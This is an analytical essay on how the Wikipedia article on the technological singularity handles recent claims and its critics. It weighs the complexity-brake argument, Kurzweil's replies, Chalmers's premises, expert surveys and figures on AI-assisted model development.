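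Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most considered version. The article reports, again citing Kahn, that he told the International Monetary Fund the singularity had begun in 2026. Clark (2026) had already published the lecture in *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter, two days after he gave it in Bangkok on 17 October. His introduction says that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He was thinking of AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep pace. But he also told the audience that AI remained under human control, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report, so what he says has begun does not yet meet the article's definition of the singularity.

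Two of Clark's forecasts help show how early a stage he means. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. For Clark, then, the closed loop that Good's argument needs is still in the future and not certain. In Bangkok he cited an internal Anthropic model in which, under certain conditions, American output could grow from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Growth of about 10% a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, but output would still take roughly seven years to double, whereas Hanson suggested it would double at least once a quarter.

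Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, made a weaker claim than the others. The article quotes him as saying on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Against Moloch's newsletter *AI Radar #27* quotes a fuller sentence but doesn't name the occasion: "I think we will realize that we were standing in the foothills". Hassabis was predicting how this period will look in hindsight, and "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, so he belongs more with the forecasters than with those who announce its arrival.

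The Wikipedia article relies on Kahn alone for its claims about the Collisons, Clark and Hassabis. Editors probably added these claims quickly, since the reference gives an access date of 22 November, the day after *Fortune* published the piece. Wikipedia generally prefers independent reporting to people's own statements, and *Fortune* is a reasonable source, but checking its quotations against the letter and the lecture would have caught the Stripe error. The Wikipedia article also omits Kahn's caution that what the singularity is, and whether we are in it, "may be a matter of interpretation".

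## How the article came to include critics, and how it treats them

In 2005 editors deleted objections to the singularity from the article because they had no published source and so counted as original research, which Wikipedia's rules prohibit. In January 2006 the article lost its good-article label, a quality mark that editors can award and withdraw, after an editor found "nothing on criticisms". Each decision was defensible, but together they look rather awkward, because nobody had replaced the deleted objections with sourced ones. Readers kept asking for criticism, while editors went on deleting one-line doubts from anonymous contributors.

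An editor who wanted a published objection to cite in 2006 could have started with *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to contribute to it in the late 1990s because he thought most conversations about the idea ranged too widely to examine any part of it closely. One contributor argued that nothing works perfectly, so some "resistive term", such as a power failure or a hostile public, would always prevent a literal singularity.

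### The luminaries of 2008

Wikipedia's sourcing rule favours famous critics, because editors may quote a well-known engineer's passing remark once a magazine has printed it but must leave out a careful argument that a reader posts on the talk page.

Much of the article's criticism comes from one magazine piece, IEEE Spectrum's *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity* (2008), which collected short opinions from well-known technologists and scientists. The current article cites it at least nine times. The citations support three of the eight critics named in the lead (Jeff Hawkins, Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore), who are named again in the body. They also support long quotations from Hawkins and Pinker and a remark about Douglas Hofstadter. Moore told the magazine that he was a skeptic but did not know why. The article leaves out that he did not know why and instead mentions that people often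 cite Moore's law in support of the singularity, which makes his doubt seem weightier than it was.

The same special report included *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann 2008), a full-length critique in which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that the idea's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity". The Wikipedia article's criticism section doesn't mention this essay, but it does report comparisons between the singularity and the Christian end times. IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the special report, *Waiting for the Rapture*, also draws this comparison and links belief in the singularity to an ancient wish to escape death. That wish might explain why some people find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

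### The complexity brake

The most developed objection in the article comes from Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. It was aimed at Kurzweil's date of 2045, and they accepted that a singularity "might one day occur". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

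1. Human-level AI requires new software as well as faster hardware.
2. Engineers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which advances irregularly and does not seem to be speeding up exponentially.
4. Duplicating a brain from scans also requires knowledge of how its parts behave, so this route depends on the same slow science.
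5. AI research seems far from building an equivalent from scratch, and its progress is not reliably exponential either.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

The complexity brake supports steps 3 and 5. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves wrote that researchers typically need "more and more specialized knowledge" and ever more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was the brain, which gets harder to understand as scientists look closer and find more variation among its neural structures.

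AI Impacts commented that Allen and Greaves's essay offers too little support for its claims about the speed of progress. Slow progress and a long way to go do not show that researchers will miss a particular date unless someone measures both the speed and the distance. This criticism seems right, because the complexity brake is a plausible tendency but Allen and Greaves never estimated how strong it is.

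Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's main arguments appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides at length.

Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and would "work until" it didn't. Kurzweil answered with a comparison to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of technology projects. The comparison is weak because physicists can explain why the averages in a gas are stable, whereas Kurzweil had mainly a record of past trends. Technology projects can also all slow down together, because engineers copy one another and compete for the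 same money.

His second argument was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every structure in the brain. Such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but he put the design information in the genome at only tens of millions. The brain's structures must therefore repeat a great deal, and he estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms. This is evidence against the claim that every circuit has its own design. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the brain is to understand, since a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated.

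Allen and Greaves had insisted that software capable of starting a singularity would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Of the claims in their essay, this one has held up worst. Kurzweil's best point, made almost in passing, was that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". The language models of the 2020s came from training large networks on text and other data, and their makers still have a poor understanding of how they work.

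The Wikipedia article covers the complexity brake in one sentence, attributes it to Allen alone and omits Kurzweil's reply. It does include Kurzweil's reply to PZ Myers about the milestone chart, although Allen is the better critic and Kurzweil's reply to him is stronger.

After describing the complexity brake, the article says that a study of patents "shows" that human creativity has diminishing returns, because patents per thousand technical workers peaked between 1850 and 1900. But if the number of workers grows tenfold while patents per worker halve, the total number of patents still grows fivefold. The article then states as fact that growing complexity leads to a "general systems collapse". Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule, editors should attribute such a contested theory to whoever holds it.

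### Pinker and Hofstadter

The article gives more space to a quotation from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker than to the complexity brake. Pinker says there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He adds that being able to imagine a future is not evidence for it, and lists domed cities, jet-pack commuting and other predictions from his childhood that never came true. He also says that processing power is not "pixie dust".

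Pinker's argument is thin because it does not address Good's reason for expecting an intelligence explosion, though he is right that imagining something does not make it likely. His list is also selective, since it leaves out imagined technologies that did arrive, such as video calls and pocket computers. His remark about processing power is a fair criticism of anyone who forecasts human-level AI from hardware alone. Allen and Greaves made the same point and explained what else engineers would need.

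Pinker does not think machine intelligence is impossible. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he called "Reasoning is but reckoning" one of the great ideas in human history and wrote that simple machines can carry out any computable function. The Wikipedia article omits this, so a reader could mistake his doubt about forecasts for doubt that machines can think.

Hofstadter's objections in 2006 were more precise. He rejected the "knee" in Kurzweil's curves, thought Kurzweil was not rigorous enough, and denied that exponential technological growth is a law like those of physics. In the 2008 feature he accepted that a singularity might happen someday, but doubted it would come within the next couple of centuries. By 2023 ChatGPT and similar systems had changed his mind, and he said in an interview that he felt humanity might soon be eclipsed.

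The article puts all of this in its criticism section and ends with his change of mind. That is better than reporting only his 2006 views, though the article's phrase "dramatic technological change in the near future" understates what he feared. His earlier objections still stand, since he could drop his long timeline without accepting any of Kurzweil's charts.

### Which objections reach Good's argument

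In 2007 editors complained that objections to Kurzweil's trends leave Good's argument untouched. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a good way to test this. In *The Singularity* (2010), he broke the case for an intelligence explosion into three premises:

- People will build AI of at least human level before long.
- Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
- Soon after that there will be AI far beyond any human, by at least as much as the most intelligent human exceeds a mouse.

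By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. Each premise has an exception for what he called defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, which would prevent people or machines from using their abilities. Neither Moore's law nor a curve of past progress appears in any of the premises.

| Objection in the article | What it bears on |
|---|---|
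| Allen and Greaves: understanding gets harder as it advances | The date of human-level AI, and perhaps the later growth |
| Pinker: processing power is not enough | Forecasts of human-level AI from hardware alone |
| Hawkins: computers can only get so big and fast | The step to AI far beyond humans |
| Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: technologies follow S-curves | The step to AI far beyond humans |
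| Martin Ford: automation would cause mass unemployment, and falling demand would end the investment | A possible defeater |
| Hofstadter and Modis: Kurzweil misreads his curves | Kurzweil's dates, but none of Chalmers's premises |
| John Gray: the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths | None of the premises |

The editors were mostly right. Someone could reject all of Kurzweil's charts and still accept all three of Chalmers's premises. The first premise allows centuries, so it could hold even if Allen and Greaves were entirely right about 2045. But the separation isn't total. If technologies usually level off, that is some reason to expect machine intelligence to level off too, although a ceiling far above human ability would still allow superintelligence.

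At least one reader drew the wrong conclusion from the mixture. In a discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the reader recalled that the Wikipedia article was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, and that they therefore dismissed the singularity altogether, "while still believing that AI was achievable". This is one anecdote, but it is the confusion the editors had complained about.

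The complexity brake can also apply to machines that design machines. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, put numbers on this version in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it can then solve a design problem twice as hard, which lets it design a mind of level √2, or about 1.4. That is only 70% of its own level of 2, so each machine appears to produce a less capable successor.

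In Naam's calculation, the AI has a fixed amount of time. If it can keep working, the result depends on how steeply the difficulty of designing smarter minds rises. If a mind of level N works at speed N, and designing a mind of level N has difficulty Nᵏ, then going from N to 2N takes (2N)ᵏ/N units of time.

| Difficulty | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 4 | Level 4 to 8 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
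| k = ½ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Hyperbolic |
| k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Exponential |
| k = 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Slower than exponential |

Each new design is harder than the last in all three rows, so all three have a complexity brake. The brake prevents a runaway only if difficulty rises faster than the ability to deal with it. In effect, Allen and Greaves argued that k is greater than zero, but to rule out an intelligence explosion they would have had to show that it is at least 1. The model is crude because it treats intelligence as one number and ignores computing power, experiments and the option of running many copies.

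### The list in the lead and the survey

An earlier version of the lead named seven prominent people who "dispute" the plausibility of a singularity. Editors later added the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. By December 2026 the lead said the eight "have historically disputed" it, while the body still said "dispute" and left Penrose out.

Editors must have added "historically" between May 2024 and December 2026. The May 2024 version had a different opening sentence, while an undated copy on Surf Wiki has the current one and includes Penrose, but still uses "dispute". "Historically" suits Allen, Moore and the computer scientist John Holland, who have died. For the others, it suggests that they have changed their minds or that events have made their views outdated. The lead gives no source for either, and its list omits Hofstadter, who did change his mind.

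The list also groups together people who disagree with one another. Penrose argues that human understanding involves something no computer can do, while Pinker holds that reasoning is computation. If Penrose is right, Chalmers's first premise may be false no matter how much time is allowed, at least for ordinary computers. Neither the lead nor the criticism section explains Penrose's argument, although a lead is supposed to summarise the body.

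A survey would give readers a better idea of expert opinion than eight names. The one in the article is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues. More respondents doubted the intelligence explosion argument than believed it, but half gave it at least an even chance of being correct. A reader of the lead would probably guess that experts were much more hostile to the argument.

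The question was also narrower than the article suggests. Respondents had to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development, then judge whether the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Someone could answer "likely" and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research. Even a tenfold acceleration need not produce a superintelligence.

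AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being correct. In the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a majority again put the chance at about even or better. Opinion had moved little, and if anything slightly towards the argument. The article includes only the first round, whose respondents had published at conferences in 2015.

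### Claude's share of its own development

Allen and Greaves put no number on the complexity brake, but the Wikipedia article now includes a figure that seems relevant to it. According to the article, Anthropic's model Claude "used RSI" (recursive self-improvement) for 1% of the steps in developing its next version in March 2026, and by November it did most or all of the work for over 25% of them. The wording is muddled, because recursive self-improvement is the whole cycle in which a system improves its successors, not a tool for a single step. Editors took the figure from Kahn's article in *Fortune* without explaining what counts as a step or whether the steps are equally long.

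The share of steps Claude does is also a weaker guide to development speed than it seems. If all steps took equally long and Claude did a quarter of them instantly, development would take three-quarters of the time, making it 1.33 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. The real effect could be larger if AI also helps with the steps people still do or runs experiments nobody would otherwise have tried.

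The figure also doesn't measure the complexity brake. If Claude took on more of the steps while the remaining problems became harder just as fast, the overall pace would stay about the same. Even a demonstrated doubling of the pace would fit hyperbolic growth, exponential growth or a single jump that later levels off. Telling them apart would require measuring several more doublings to see whether the intervals between them shrink. The article also quotes Anthropic's forecast that "dramatically accelerated AI progress" due to AI itself was "imminent", which the company made in the prospectus for its initial public offering, while it was selling shares.

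The Wikipedia article gives the figure for Claude's share of the steps at the end of its discussion of self-improvement. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake appears much further down, under criticism, and readers have to connect the two themselves. An editor who wanted to set the figure against Allen and Greaves would first need a published source that does so, because the rule against original research, which editors used to remove the unsourced objections in 2005, also applies to evidence against the critics.
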